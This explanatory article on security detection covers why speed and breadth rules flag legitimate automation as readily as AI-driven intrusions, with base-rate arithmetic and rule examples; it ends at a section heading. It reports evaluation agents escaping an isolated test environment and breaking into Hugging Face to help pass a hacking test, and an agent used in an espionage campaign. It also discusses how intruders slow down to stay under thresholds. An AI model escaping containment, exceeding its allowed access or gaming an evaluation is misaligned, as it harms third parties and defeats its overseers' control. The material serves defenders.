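# False positives from legitimate automation when flagging AI-driven intrusions

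## What AI-driven intrusions and ordinary automation have in common

In computer security, a false positive is an alert on activity that is not an attack. Companies cause many false positives with their own software, because programs that configure servers, build code, copy data overnight or test the company's defenses sometimes behave as an intruder would. This overlap matters more now that some intrusions are AI-driven, meaning that an AI agent chooses and carries out most of the steps. Such intrusions are fast, parallel and wide-ranging, as is much authorized automation. A rule that flags speed or breadth therefore flags both, and someone has to tell them apart.

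### Telemetry, rules and alerts

Defenders work from telemetry, the records that hosts, networks and cloud services keep of what happens on them. One record might show that an account logged in to a file server at 03:12, another that a word processor started a command shell. Much of the telemetry on individual computers comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records process behavior and raises alerts or blocks actions. A detection rule is a condition that a program checks against the records, such as failed logins by one account on more than twenty machines within five minutes. When the records meet the condition, the program sends an alert to the security operations center (SOC), the team that investigates alerts.

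Speed and breadth rules don't take purpose into account. A speed rule fires when one source performs more than a set number of actions within a time window. A breadth rule fires when one source touches more than a set number of different targets.

A service account is an account that a program, rather than a person, uses to log in. It can be active at any hour, and when it does something odd, there is no user to call. Its key or password is usually stored in a file or a credential store, and an intruder who copies it can act as the program.

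Several kinds of authorized software trip such rules. Infrastructure automation logs in to servers, or calls a cloud provider's interface, to bring each machine to a prescribed configuration. A build pipeline (CI/CD) builds, tests and deploys software whenever a developer changes the code, often on machines that exist only for the length of the job. Robotic process automation (RPA) uses software robots to operate applications through their user interfaces, as a clerk would. In an authorized attack test, people or programs attack a company's systems with its permission, using the methods of real intruders, to find weaknesses. In an AI agent, a language model works in a loop, choosing actions that tools then carry out; a coding agent writes and runs code on a developer's machine or in a build pipeline. A configuration script or an RPA robot mostly repeats steps that its author fixed in advance,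 whereas an AI agent chooses each step based on the last result, so two runs of the same task can leave quite different records.

### Two intrusions as they appear in the logs

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company named GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence to be backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organizations and breached a handful of them. The agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, it worked for one to four hours and needed two to ten minutes of a human operator's time.

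Most individual steps were unremarkable. The agent scanned address ranges, listed hundreds of services, tried stolen credentials against internal interfaces, databases and logging systems, and queried the databases it could access. It relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools, which authorized testers also use. The attackers' framework split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation.

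Anthropic's web summary first gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. On 14 November 2025, a day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests at the peak, "often multiple per second", a difference of about a thousandfold for anyone setting a detection threshold. Even the corrected figure doesn't show what a victim would have counted, because Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, not the targets' own telemetry, and gives no breakdown of the requests by target. The rate on any one of the thirty networks may have been much lower.

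The second case is better documented. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an isolated environment at OpenAI. They found a way out to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for material that would help them pass. No person directed the individual steps. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

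The victim published its own reconstruction, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints, gives about 17,600 recovered actions in some 6,280 clusters, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. The counts by day appear in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's digest of the reconstruction:

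| Day (UTC) | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up a command channel |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance at low volume |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through server clusters and the network |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network, stolen credentials, source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, cleaning up |

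The days add up to 17,613 actions, the same total that Hugging Face shows in an animated replay of the incident. The company recovered the actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine, and afterwards matched them to its own platform logs. Much of the first two days' activity took place on other people's systems. The total is therefore not the number of events that Hugging Face's rules could have caught at the time. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July, and 12,699 of the actions fall on those three days.

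The agents' 17,613 actions over four and a half days average fewer than three a minute, and even on the Saturday the average was only about one every eleven seconds. These averages hide bursts, and many agents shared the work. Still, a busy administrator at a terminal can keep up one command every eleven seconds for a while, though not for a day and a night. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* documents a much faster burst in an AI-run intrusion into Amazon's cloud, with 56 calls to the provider's interface in 141 milliseconds, or nearly 400 a second. That intrusion spanned sixteen days, so the burst was a very small part of it. "Machine speed" therefore covers a range of several thousandfold, and an AI-driven intrusion can spend days at the slow end.

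### The same traits in authorized software

Most of this activity would look normal coming from a company's own programs. Several requests a second is an ordinary load for a configuration tool that updates a few hundred servers. Many build pipelines run work in parallel on short-lived machines, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) similarly describes the intrusion as a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. This parallelism causes problems for a rule that counts activity per source. If every machine has its own address, each machine's share of the work is too small to reach the threshold. If all of them connect through one shared gateway, they look like a single, unusually busy computer.

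Breadth of access is no better at separating intrusions from ordinary automation. According to noze, the agents in the July intrusion reached 181 devices on Hugging Face's private network. IT inventory tools are designed to do something similar. Liongard, which makes one, warns customers that its tool can request every user and group in the company directory in a single sweep. That sweep includes any honeytokens, which are decoy accounts that nobody has a legitimate reason to look up. Microsoft's monitoring product Sentinel may then flag the tool for account discovery, a standard early step in a break-in.

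Activity at odd hours used to be a useful hint of an intrusion, but legitimate automation often runs then too. The agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend, when fewer people were watching. Backups, patches and large builds also run at night and on weekends, because fewer people are working. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a small demonstration of how scheduled jobs can trigger a simple detector. The demonstration divided artificial network traffic into time windows and applied a statistical threshold together with a standard anomaly detector. The combination flagged harmless periodic traffic of the kind that scheduled backups produce. Because the data were synthetic, the demonstration illustrates how these false positives arise, but not how often they occur on a real network.

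AI-driven intrusions and ordinary automation can both produce repeated failures. Fortune (2026) reported, from Hugging Face's account, that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* describe agents that switched channels when something blocked them and kept returning to earlier leads. A run of failures followed by another attempt may come from an intruder looking for a way in, or from a program whose password has expired. Expel, a company that investigates alerts for other firms, lists failed logins after an automated password change among the harmless causes its analysts record. Unattended software often retries on a timer and can keep failing until somebody notices.

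The tools overlap as well. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) covers machine-speed intrusions in which attackers use agentic penetration-testing frameworks, a type of software an authorized tester might also run. But Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which attackers' AI agents left distinct operational traces even though they used standard tools. A rule that only counts events or targets does not use these traces.

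### Why human pace once worked as a yardstick

Reconnaissance and failed attempts take a human intruder time, according to SC Media, and the intruder has to decide how long a target is worth the trouble. Scanners and password-guessing programs have long made parts of a break-in fast, but those parts came in bursts, with pauses while somebody read the output and thought about it.

The bursts stood out because of where they came from. An accountant does not log in to sixty servers in a minute, so if the accountant's account did, a program was running where none should be, and that was worth an alert. In many companies, an administrator could name the few machines that had good reason to behave this way, such as backup and management servers. Defenders could therefore treat activity faster than a person as probably an intruder, even though speed only indicates whether a person or a program is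 at work.

Both reasons for relying on speed rules have weakened. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that organizations should stop assuming that a sophisticated intrusion is constrained by the attention and coordination limits of individual people. Legitimate automation has also spread, with build jobs, software robots and coding agents now acting from developers' laptops and ordinary user accounts as well as from a short list of servers. Speed rules still fire on AI-driven intrusions that are fast enough, but an alert for exceeding human pace now shows only that software is running, which is always the case on a modern network.

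### A misfiring rule and a correct match on harmless activity

Alerts on harmless activity arise in two ways, which need different remedies. Sometimes the rule's logic or data are wrong, and it reports something that did not happen. Expel gives the example of a login flagged as coming from outside the United States when the address was in Kentucky. In other cases the rule correctly detects the behavior it was written to find, but the behavior is harmless, as when a rule that looks for programs querying the whole directory flags an inventory tool.

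Several products distinguish alerts on expected activity from false positives. When an analyst closes an incident in Sentinel, Microsoft requires one of five classifications, including "benign positive – suspicious but expected" and two types of false positive, one for incorrect alert logic and one for incorrect data. Microsoft's examples of a benign positive are a penetration test and the known activity of an approved application. WithSecure's *Closed Resolutions for Broad Context Detections* similarly separates "accepted behavior" from "false positive". Others use "false positive" more loosely. Liongard, for example, applies it to the alert on its directory sweep, which is a benign positive by Microsoft's definitions. Both kinds are false positives in the broad sense of an alert on activity that is not an attack.

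When a behavioral rule fires, it has usually matched the behavior it was written to detect, but the activity is harmless. According to Expel's guidance, most behavioral signatures end up in its "benign" category. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *Penetration testing tool activity attempt* (2026) describes a rule that fires when a penetration testing tool calls a cloud application's interface, and advises the analyst to check whether a test is under way.

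An engineer can repair a misfiring rule by correcting the location data or the logic, but when legitimate automation does exactly what a rule is meant to detect, there is no error to correct. If the engineer rewrites the rule to ignore directory-wide queries, it will ignore an intruder's queries too. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved AI agents on company computers, gives the extreme case of two programs that run the same script through the same shell with the same pattern of connections. Only one is an AI agent, and the two differ only in the remote service they contact. A rule that considers behavior alone must flag both or neither. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the company authorized the program, which is a matter of identity and policy. Even authorized activity can be unsafe, as OpenAI found after its responders traced a port-sweep alert on 27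 June to one of its own evaluations and let the run continue.

Both kinds of alert take an analyst about the same amount of work, because the analyst has to investigate an alert to learn that it is harmless. *Detecting Shadow AI* puts the time at a few minutes per alert. At five minutes each, a hundred alerts a day take more than eight hours, one person's entire shift. The disruption is greater if the response reaches beyond the SOC. According to the same study, a detector that interrupts developers at every build loses their trust within a day.

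## Setting a speed or breadth threshold and estimating its false alarms

An engineer who writes a speed or breadth rule chooses what to count, over what period, and what count triggers an alert. Those choices determine which legitimate programs trigger the rule. The engineer can then use simple arithmetic to estimate roughly how many false alerts the rule will produce and how rarely an alert will be real.

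### Three forms of rule

Most such rules count repeated events from one source ("event_count"), count the different values in a field ("value_count"), or detect particular events in a particular order ("temporal_ordered"). Graylog's *Sigma Rules* lists these names, which come from Sigma, an open format for detection rules.

A count rule fires when one source has produced more than N events in the last W seconds. In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) describe a research system for security operations centers that begins with such a rule, which fires when one machine makes more than 25 authentications within 10 seconds. They chose these numbers to catch credential spraying, in which an intruder tries a few common passwords on many accounts, while ignoring predictable spikes from batch jobs. Their data came from a set of records that Los Alamos National Laboratory published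 in 2015, which covers 58 days on its own network and marks the attacks of an authorized test team.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested how quickly this rule fires on an artificial stream of ten events a second. It sent an alert after 2.31 seconds on average, which mostly reflects the speed of the stream, since a source needs about 2.5 seconds to produce 25 events at that rate. They don't report how often the rule fires on harmless activity. Their precision of 0.91 (the share of alerts that are real attacks) and recall of 0.87 (the share of real attacks that the detector finds) are for a trained model that takes over after an alert. No published measurement therefore supports the claim that the threshold ignores batch jobs.

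A breadth rule counts distinct targets within the same kind of window and fires when there are at least K. TeskaLabs' *window correlation rule example* flags network scanning when one address tries to reach 25 or more different addresses within a window of two one-minute steps. It counts only connections that a firewall denied or dropped.

A sequence rule fires when one account passes through several stages of an attack, in order, within T minutes. The stages together are called a kill chain. *Hunting Compressed Kill Chains* includes a query of this kind for the log-search product Splunk. It looks for a login, a program start and outbound web traffic by the same user within five minutes, plus at least two suspicious details, such as a command shell or a web address containing "/download". A second query in the article flags a password or login-security change and a file access within ten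 minutes of each other. It doesn't check which came first, so it also matches someone who opens a file and then changes a password.

Fixed windows can miss a burst that straddles a boundary. With ten-second windows and a threshold of 25 logins, a burst of 40 may be counted as 20 and 20, which triggers no alert. A sliding window avoids this because the program recounts the preceding ten seconds each time an event arrives.

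### One update on 400 servers

Suppose a company has to install an update on 400 Windows servers. Its management server logs in to each one with a service account and starts a command shell, which downloads and runs the installer. Each installation takes 30 seconds, so the whole update takes four minutes if the management server handles 50 machines at a time, or twenty if it handles ten at a time to limit the damage from a bad update. The company could also have each server fetch the update itself, through a scheduled task that runs under that server's own account.

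The table shows what simplified versions of the three rules do in each case.

| How the update reaches the servers | More than 25 logins in 10 seconds, per source | 25 or more targets in 2 minutes, per source | Login, program start and download within 5 minutes, per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed to 50 at a time | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Pushed to 10 at a time | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| Fetched by each server | Silent | Silent | Fires, up to 400 times |

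In the first case, the management server makes 50 logins at the start of each batch, twice what the count rule allows. When it updates ten servers at a time, it never makes more than ten logins in ten seconds, but it still reaches about 40 servers in two minutes. When the servers fetch the update themselves, each one logs in once and contacts one target, so neither the count rule nor the breadth rule fires. The sequence rule still fires, because remote installation works by logging in, starting a program and downloading something.

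The update is the same in all three rows. An engineer who reduces the number of parallel installations from 50 to 10 stops the count rule from flagging the update but changes nothing relevant to security. An intruder using a compromised management server to install ransomware could make the same change and get the same results.

Small details of a rule can matter as much as its threshold. TeskaLabs' version of the breadth rule counts only blocked connections, so it would raise no alert for any row if the firewall lets the management server through. It would still catch a scanner whose connections are repeatedly blocked, but not an intruder who uses permitted routes. The published Splunk query would probably miss the update if the servers ran Linux, because it searches for the names of Windows shells. It would also miss a download from an internal server whose traffic never passes through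 the web proxy.

The number of alerts depends on how the monitoring product groups them. In the first row, a count rule that sends an alert for every login above the threshold would send 25 alerts for each batch and 200 for the whole update. A product that groups alerts by source and hour would show the analyst one alert. A vendor's figure for "false positives per day" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows whether it counts individual or grouped alerts.

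### The July intrusion against the same threshold

The SENTINEL-RL threshold works out to 150 authentications a minute. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 averaged about 163 recovered actions an hour, which is fewer than three a minute and roughly a fiftieth of the threshold.

The comparison is rough because an average can hide bursts. A source that makes 26 logins within ten seconds triggers the rule, even if it is idle for the rest of the day. The burst that Elastic documented would have easily exceeded the threshold if the rule had counted cloud calls.

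Actions are also not the same as authentications. One action might be a script that opens hundreds of connections, and another might read a local file without any login. The agents had little need to guess passwords, so they could skip the step that a rule for credential spraying detects. noze reports that they took a signing key from one of the clusters and used it to issue their own valid identity tokens, and that a single stolen credential gave them administrator access to several clusters.

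A single agent may also be too slow to trigger the rule. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, timed their own test agents, built on GPT-4o, and found that they typically answered within 1.7 seconds. An agent that makes one login per step at that pace manages about six in ten seconds. To exceed 25, it has to start a script or a scanner, or several agents have to share an address. In the first case, the rule detects the script or scanner, and administrators launch similar tools every day.

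### What a lower threshold lets in

A defender might respond by lowering the threshold to about three authentications a minute. Vallabhaneni and colleagues put a day of traffic on the Los Alamos network at roughly 24 million authentications. The network had 17,684 machines, so each averaged about 0.94 authentications a minute over the full day, and the new threshold would be only about three times that average.

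If each machine's authentications arrived at random at this average rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of three or more in any one minute:

1 − e^(−0.94) × (1 + 0.94 + 0.94²/2) ≈ 0.07

The average machine would exceed the threshold in about 7 percent of minutes, or 100 minutes a day. Across the network, that adds up to about 1.8 million machine-minutes a day with no intruder present. At the original threshold, the same calculation gives practically zero, because a machine averaging 0.16 authentications per ten seconds would almost never reach 26 by chance.

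Real traffic is far less even. Vallabhaneni and colleagues note that a few machines, such as file servers and domain controllers (which check everyone's logins), account for a massive share of it. Under the low threshold, many laptops would seldom trip the rule, while some servers would trip it nearly all the time. The calculation still suggests that a high threshold fires mainly on programs that work in bursts, such as the update to the 400 servers, and that a low one also fires on ordinary traffic.

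Any threshold involves a trade-off between catching intrusions and avoiding false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes this trade-off with a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. At one end the detector never raises an alarm, and at the other it flags every event, including all the intrusions. Lowering the threshold only moves the detector along this curve, so catching more intrusions without raising the false alarm rate requires better information.

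### The base-rate arithmetic

The rarer attacks are, the more accurate a detection rule has to be. Axelsson's paper, which first made this point for intrusion detection, begins with a medical example. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because the 1 percent of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. People tend to overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

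For alerts, let I stand for an intrusion and A for an alert. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is real:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

P(A|I) is the recall. P(A|not I) is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that set off the rule. The result, P(I|A), is the precision.

A rule that most people would call accurate can still produce almost entirely false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a company has 50,000 automated sessions a day, where a session is one run of a program under one account, and one session in 100 days belongs to an attacker. The rule detects 99 percent of attacker sessions and fires on 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It produces about 50 false alerts a day. Over 100 days, that is about 5,000 false alerts and an expected 0.99 real ones, so about one alert in 5,000 is real.

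| False-positive rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 a day | 1 in about 5,000 |
| 0.02% | 10 a day | 1 in about 1,000 |
| About 2 in a million | 1 in about 11 days | 1 in 10 |

The second row gives the false-positive rate the company needs if it can handle ten false alerts a day, which is 10 divided by 50,000 daily sessions, or 0.02 percent. The third row sets a precision target of one real alert in ten. That allows nine false alerts for every true one, or about 8.9 in 100 days. Over five million sessions, the rate is 1.8 per million, less than 1/500 of the rate in the first row.

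Better recall hardly helps here. If the rule caught every attack instead of 99 percent of them, one in 5,000 alerts would be real instead of one in 5,050. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise the share of real alerts almost tenfold.

Axelsson's example was more favorable to the detector, with a base rate 100 times higher than that of the company in the example above. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen users that each day produces a million audit records and faces two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day. A false-positive rate of one in 100,000 then produces one false alarm a day, so even a detector that catches every intrusion is right only two times in three. At a rate of one in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and about 2 percent of the alarms are real. Axelsson expected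 the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

The example assumes that the intrusion uses only one session. That is too pessimistic for an AI-driven intrusion, which may use many. If the attack involved 100 sessions and the rule caught 99 of them, about one alert in 52 over the period would be real. But the real alerts might all arrive on the same day, and every alert on the other 99 days would still be false.

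### How many false alerts a team can afford

The ten alerts a day in the second row are an alert budget, the number of false positives a team has time to investigate each day. *Hunting Compressed Kill Chains* puts the limit at five to ten a day for every thousand machines, and warns that beyond this analysts burn out and start to ignore alerts. The article offers this figure as practical advice, without supporting data. For a company with 10,000 machines, the limit would be 50 to 100 false alerts a day, which would take about four to eight hours to investigate at five minutes each.

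The budget has to cover every rule the team runs, so a speed rule that uses ten alerts a day leaves ten fewer for the others. Many teams already get far more alerts than they could investigate. Vallabhaneni and colleagues, citing industry surveys from 2023, put the load of a standard security operations center at 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day. At five minutes each, investigating even 10,000 alerts would take more than 100 people working full shifts.

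Alerts that stay within the budget can still be too unreliable to believe. In the second row of the table, an analyst closes about a thousand harmless alerts for each real one. Axelsson discusses how this affects the person on duty in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the longer journal version of the paper. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security and turned to research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alarms are false. Axelsson concluded that if too small a share of the alarms were real, the security officer would learn to ignore all of them, even when there were few enough to investigate.

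Axelsson cites old advice to burglars to defeat an electronic alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. A network intruder could similarly move during the monthly update, when false alarms are also common.

### Estimating the rate before the rule goes live

The easiest way to estimate a rule's false alarms is to run it over old telemetry and count them, though the average can mislead. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of AI systems for investigating alerts, observes that false positives in production "are rarely random" and come from legitimate work that resembles an attack. Its artificial test data therefore include labeled look-alikes, so that the experimenters can trace each false positive to a cause. These include engineers responding to an outage, the launch of a new service, nightly backups and programs new to the detector.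 A single outage produces 20 to 70 events across six data sources.

A rate of 50 false alerts a day may thus come from 50 unrelated causes or from one backup job that trips the rule 50 times. The difference matters for the budget. If each of the 400 servers fetches its update once a month and sets off the sequence rule, the average is about 13 alerts a day. But all 400 alerts arrive on the same night, and at five minutes each they take 33 hours to review. A two-week trial with no updates would miss them. The trial period needs to include a round of updates, the end of a month and, if possible, an outage. The engineer should look at the worst day and the busiest sources as well as the average.

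Very low false-positive rates take a long time to confirm. If a rule fires on none of n independent harmless sessions, we can be 95 percent confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. To confirm the 1.8 in a million from the table, the company would need around 1.7 million sessions without a false alert, or 34 days of traffic. Because false alarms come in clusters, the sessions are not independent, and the company would need even more of them.

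Past telemetry is even less useful for estimating recall, because it contains few attacks or none. By the same rule of thumb, confirming a recall of 99 percent takes about 300 attacks without a miss. At one attack in 100 days, the company would wait 82 years. *Hunting Compressed Kill Chains* instead recommends taking the records of a real incident, compressing them into five or ten minutes without changing the order of events, and replaying them in a test copy of the log system. The replay shows whether the necessary records exist and whether the query joins them correctly. It can't show how often real attackers move that fast, because the engineer chose the speed.

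### How much speed says about the attacker

The arithmetic so far assumes the attack is fast enough to trigger the rule, but security practitioners disagree about how often that is true.

trackr.live's *Countering Adversary AI Agents That Run the Whole Operation*, a response to the GTG-1002 campaign, calls an attacker's tempo the "loudest signal" a defender has. It recommends measuring the time between successive actions by the same identity and looking for gaps that are both very regular and shorter than a second. It also suggests watching for a single account that moves from one kind of system to another without pausing.

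This approach needs accurate clocks. According to trackr.live, the measurement breaks down when machines' clocks differ, or when a relay collects login records and timestamps them on arrival. Forty logins spread over ten minutes can then appear to fall in the same second, and a count rule flags a burst that never happened.

Supporters of this view also concede that legitimate software is just as fast. trackr.live warns of false positives from service accounts that "also behave like robots". *Hunting Compressed Kill Chains* describes a login, a program start and outbound traffic within five minutes as "Not human", then explains that its query is triggered by either an attacker or automation that the company should exempt. With one hostile session among five million, the cause is nearly always automation.

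Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026) that "machine speed" describes a very small subset of attacks. Automated attacks are old, and the fastest involved no AI. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. Language models are slow compared with ordinary code. The most damaging intrusions, ransomware and espionage, still depend largely on people once the attacker is inside, and Hutchins sees little sign that those people are turning to AI agents.

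Hutchins also cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike on breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another one or to a more powerful account. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and it had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT appeared. This is good evidence that attackers were speeding up without AI, but it can't show how much AI has added since.

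Newer test results also weaken the argument that AI agents are poor intruders. Hutchins points to a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model Mythos Preview took over an undefended simulated network in only three of ten attempts. In December 2026 the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two newer models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run, again with no active defenders. But Hutchins's main claim is about how many attackers use AI agents, which a laboratory test can't settle.

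If Hutchins is right and only one attack in ten moves fast enough to trip the rule, the rule's recall over all attacks falls from 99 percent to about 10 percent. Harmless software still triggers 50 false alerts a day, so only about one alert in 50,000 is real. If most intruders do come to use fast agents, the ratio returns to one in 5,000, which is still poor. Speed alone is weak grounds for an alert on either view, and the disagreement is really about whether speed is useful alongside other evidence.

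An intruder can also slow down to stay under a speed threshold. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on 14 interviews with specialists to rate twelve possible signs of an AI system operating outside human control. They gave activity at a non-human pace a low value because it is easy to disguise. They were considering what outside observers could detect from mostly public sources, so the rating doesn't apply directly to a company with full access to its own logs. Such a company still faces the problem of disguise, since an agent can wait between logins as easily as a script can.

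*Hunting Compressed Kill Chains* argues that attackers who stretch a five-minute sequence to ten minutes to avoid the rule give the defender more time for other rules to fire. Whether this works depends on how tight the limit is. The SENTINEL-RL threshold lets a machine make 25 authentications every ten seconds, or 216,000 a day, without an alert. An intruder who keeps to that limit can log in to 400 servers in under three minutes. Stretching the same job to an hour would require a limit of about seven authentications a minute, which many legitimate programs exceed.

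Even where a fast pace shows that software is at work, it doesn't distinguish an AI agent from a simple script. Reworr and Volkov ran decoy servers on the internet for about three months and recorded more than eight million interactions. Most of the bots responded in under 1.7 seconds, as did the AI agents in their own tests. To find probable AI agents, they had to plant instructions that only a reader of English could follow, and they used timing only to rule out people. They found eight candidates. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) also rely on behavior rather than speed. Their decoy services ask a visitor to name its model and write short texts. They identified which of 15 models was at work about 90 percent of the time, accepting the stated name when it looked valid and otherwise judging by the writing. Their method tells attacking agents apart, but they did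 not test whether it can separate attackers from a company's own programs.

Hutchins prefers alerts on actions that ordinary work almost never involves. His main example is credential dumping, in which an intruder copies stored password data out of a computer's memory. He argues that these alerts are so rarely false that they should isolate the machine and lock the account without waiting for an analyst. If each alert takes an analyst five minutes, one with six ahead of it waits 30 minutes, which is longer than the average breakout time of 29 minutes. A speed or breadth rule can't safely trigger the same response, because on the night of the update it would cut off the management server when only some of the 400 servers had been updated.

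## Identifying the servers, build pipelines and software robots that trip the rules

When a rule fires on the monthly update, the alert shows an account, a source machine, a time and perhaps a list of targets, but probably doesn't mention an update. Most of the effort in closing the alert goes into working out which program was running and whether the company meant it to run. An analyst can do this faster if they know what each kind of automation leaves in the logs and which field identifies it.

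Public detection rules often list the harmless activity expected to trigger them. Sigma rules have a "falsepositives" field for this, and Elastic's rules come with a longer guide for the analyst. The lists rarely include counts, so they show that a backup tool can set off a rule but not how often.

### Configuration, deployment and backup tools

Infrastructure automation usually starts on a timer or when an administrator approves a change. It runs under a service account with administrator rights on many machines because it needs them to install software. Intruders want the same rights for lateral movement, which means using one compromised machine to get into others on the same network. Windows has only a few built-in ways to run a command on another computer, so management tools and intruders often use the same one.

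| Tool | Typical traces | Attack it resembles | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration management | Remote command sessions on many servers within minutes | Lateral movement | Source machine, and whether every server ran the same script |
| Software deployment | Installers that a Windows management service starts | Remote execution | Deployment server's own job record |
| Backup | A login, a new service, then removal of the service | Remote execution through a service | Source machine and the backup job's start time |
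| Monitoring | Short sessions on every server at a fixed interval | Reconnaissance | The interval, and whether the commands only read data |
| Cloud inventory | Read-only calls to many cloud services | Cloud reconnaissance | Role name and the kinds of call |

PowerShell, the Windows command language, can run commands on another machine through the WinRM service. A process named wsmprovhost.exe then appears on the receiving machine, and network records show a connection to port 5985 or 5986. *Remote PowerShell Session Host Process (WinRM)* (Rodriguez, 2019) is a Sigma rule that detects the process and lists monitoring as a harmless cause. *Remote PowerShell Sessions Network Connections (WinRM)* (Rodriguez, 2019) detects the connections instead and rates them as high severity. Neither rule distinguishes sessions by purpose. A configuration tool that connects to 400 servers through WinRM every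 half hour would match at least 19,200 times a day.

An investigation guide on detection.fyi, a catalog of public rules, advises analysts to check whether the same PowerShell script appears on several machines (*Potential PowerShell Obfuscation via Invalid Escape Sequences*). A match can mean reused automation or a wider attack. The check lets an analyst investigate 400 alerts together, but the analyst still has to find out who sent the script.

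Analysts often check a program's parent process, the process that started it. Deployment tools can be harder to recognize because their names may not appear there. With Microsoft's Configuration Manager, which companies use to install software on Windows machines, analysts might expect to see the tool's client, CcmExec.exe. SpecterOps' *Unmasking SCCM Application Execution* (2026) examines why they find WmiPrvSE.exe instead. That process belongs to Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), an administration service that intruders also use to start programs remotely.

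Intruders and legitimate administration tools use such similar methods that blocking the intruders can break the tools. Windows has an optional setting that blocks programs started through WMI or the remote administration tool PsExec. Tenable's *Ensure 'ASR: Block process creations originating from PSExec and WMI commands' is set to 'Audit' or higher* includes a warning that the setting is incompatible with Configuration Manager, whose client depends on WMI commands. Recast Software, which makes administration tools, tells customers to exempt several programs from the setting, including WmiPrvSE.exe.

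Backup software can trip rules every day. McGlynn, in *Trying to understand Microsoft Defender for Identity allert*, asked on the forum of Veeam, a backup vendor, about a daily alert that the backup server had made a "remote code execution attempt" on two domain controllers by creating a service. A Veeam product manager explained that the software logs in remotely, installs a small helper that prepares the data for a consistent copy, and uninstalls it afterwards. The alert described the activity correctly but wrongly treated it as malicious. Microsoft's *Detections improvements to reduce noise and improve accuracy* lists this alert among those the company reworked.

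PsExec also works by installing a temporary service, which Windows logs as event 7045. The rule *PsExec Service Installation* (Patzke, 2017) combines this event with PsExec's usual service name, PSEXESVC. The name separates PsExec from a backup helper, but an intruder can change it. Sigma's broader rule, *Remote Service Creation*, matches a login followed by any new service, so Veeam's helper would also trigger it during a backup. The rule's "falsepositives" field contains only "Unknown", which does not mean there are none. Splunk lists administrators and software management tools as harmless causes of remote service creation.

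### Cloud inventory tools

In the cloud, a program can list every server, database and account through the provider's interface without logging in to any of them. Companies do this to track costs, check compliance and keep asset records current, but an intruder with a stolen access key also does it to find out what the key gives access to.

Elastic's rule *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* (2024), last updated in November 2026, fires when one identity makes more than five different kinds of read-only call to Amazon's cloud (AWS) within ten seconds. Repeated calls of the same kind count only once, so a script that requests the server list a thousand times does not trigger an alert, but one that requests lists of servers, roles, keys, storage buckets, databases and functions once each does.

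The guide lists these harmless causes: security scanners, build pipelines, the inventory tools AWS Config and Cloud Custodian, scripts that fill an asset database, and Terraform, which creates cloud resources from a written description. The query is narrower than this list suggests because it counts only calls from Amazon's command-line tool. A product that calls AWS through its own library won't set it off, and neither will an intruder who does the same. The query also counts calls in fixed ten-second windows, so it can miss a burst that straddles two of them.

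Elastic suggests checking three things before closing an alert: whether the identity belongs to documented automation, whether the calls fit a known inventory or cost-reporting job, and whether the time fits an approved maintenance schedule. All three need a written record of the monitored company's automation, which the cloud logs don't contain.

### Build pipelines

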